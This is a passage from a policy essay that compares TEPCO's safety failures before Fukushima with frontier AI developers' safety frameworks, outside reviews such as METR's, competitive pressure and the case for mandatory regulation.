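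Where the law demands something more than Anthropic's policy, or something different, the company addresses this in other documents. It also does not adopt California's definition of catastrophic risk. This keeps a legal definition from limiting what the company considers dangerous. It may also keep the company's more ambitious goals out of the document that the state can enforce, though this is inferred from how the policy is organised, and Anthropic has not stated it as a motive.

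Mengesha describes comparable internal triggers at other companies. OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" risk levels, and Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels". Both call for stronger safeguards as models improve. It is unclear from this description whether either company's current framework makes its safeguards depend on rivals or on the law, so Anthropic's clauses may not be typical of the industry.

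### Where the comparison breaks down

TEPCO's engineers could compare a wave height with the height of the ground, but AI developers have no settled unit of danger. Anthropic concedes that its research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company cannot stop at a minimum that has not been agreed, so the phrase "minimum treated as a ceiling" describes AI less well than nuclear power. The lack of a minimum also makes it harder to tell whether a developer has ignored a danger or honestly disagreed about one.

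The gap between what developers and their regulators know is probably wider than it was for TEPCO. NISA could have asked its own experts to move a published earthquake model down the trench, but nobody outside an AI company can repeat a test on a model they have never seen. Even METR, which had unusual access, could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed that evidence because it could accelerate other developers. This makes some sense, since publishing how one company speeds up its research might speed up everyone's, whereas publishing a tsunami estimate does not make the wave higher. But a company with something to hide could give the same reason, so someone outside the company has to see the full evidence.

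Timescales are also shorter in AI development. More than two and a half years passed between Muto's decision and the tsunami. METR's review of Anthropic's July models appeared in November, a few days before a newer model's safety report. A developer that waits for a long study may get an answer about a system it has already replaced. But it can change a model it hosts itself within days, while a sea wall takes years to build. The case for interim measures is therefore stronger in AI than it was at Fukushima, and construction time is a weaker excuse for delay.

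Nuclear regulators also learned from accidents over decades. Mengesha argues that this may not be possible with AI, because the harm could be more severe and the time to respond shorter.

TEPCO sold electricity in its own region without serious competition, so it would not have lost customers by building a seawall. A developer that delays a model may lose both customers and researchers to a rival. Competition gives developers a better excuse than TEPCO had, but it gives outsiders more reason to worry. TEPCO neglected the tsunami danger even without competition, so removing competition would not be enough to make developers careful.

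A single case also proves little about companies in general. Hatz points to this problem and to the lack of any direct test of what would have happened otherwise. Japan Atomic Power's waterproof doors provide some comparison, but two utilities in one country are a small sample. Hatz replies that differences between the fields can be informative, and the contrast in construction time is one example. The TEPCO case is more useful for understanding how a company can fail than for predicting how often AI developers will.

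### The case for enforcement

All five duties could fail if developers are free to ignore them. In Japan, the utilities' voluntary severe-accident measures proved too weak. NISA also left earthquake reinforcement to TEPCO, which did not carry it out at the three reactors that later melted down. Even after the accident, TEPCO left its promise to exceed the standards out of its draft safety programme. A developer's announcement that it accepts the duties would therefore be weak evidence that it will carry them out.

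Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the parliamentary commission, co-wrote *10 years after Fukushima, safety is still nuclear power's greatest challenge* for The Conversation. He and his co-author credited Onagawa's survival to its owner's "proactive safety culture", but also wrote that effective regulation was necessary.

The best counterexample is the US nuclear power industry, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes as an unusually effective case of self-regulation. The paper attributes much of this to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which has close links to the industry's mutual insurer. An accident at one plant would hurt every company's reputation, so each has a reason to watch the others. AI developers may share that interest. But federal regulators can still revoke a careless nuclear plant operator's licence, and some scholars think the system depends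 on a constant threat of tighter regulation. Japan's utilities also shared a reputation, yet they used their federation to resist new rules. The threat of enforcement may explain much of the difference, though the two countries differed in other ways too.

Some developers accept part of this argument. Anthropic writes that third parties should probably judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, as the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. TEPCO's federation never asked for anything similar. Still, supporting regulation in general is easier than supporting a particular rule that would delay one's next product.

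An AI regulator could require developers to report alarming internal results by a deadline, even if the results are uncertain, and to state what they will do in the meantime. This would not require a complete list of hazards, which nobody has. To check that developers did what they said, the regulator would need staff who can repeat the tests and the power to see unredacted evidence. Otherwise it would end up relying on the industry's judgement, as NISA did. Developers can adopt the five duties now, without waiting for legislation, but the Japanese record is a strong reason to make them mandatory.

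### Outside tests and a company's own effort

The TEPCO case cannot show that companies relax once outsiders have checked their work, or that government tests will therefore lead AI developers to do less testing of their own. NISA accepted the JSCE method without examining it, and TEPCO did the calculations, so TEPCO relied on an approved method, not on an independent test of its plant. There is also no comparable period in which TEPCO worked without NISA's approval, so nobody can say whether it would have tried harder.

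However, the prospect of scrutiny helped lead to TEPCO's most important safety analysis. The company's engineers arranged the 2008 calculation partly because they expected trouble from the backcheck's outside reviewers.

Something similar may have happened at Anthropic. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected that the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines anticipated in the review. The outside criticism apparently gave the company more work to do instead of substituting for its own work, but Anthropic had agreed to the review, and a less willing company might respond differently.

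To answer the question, researchers would have to compare how much testing developers do themselves before and after outsiders begin testing their models, preferably using similar models that outsiders don't test as a control. They could do this only if companies published how many staff and how much computing power they devote to their own safety tests.
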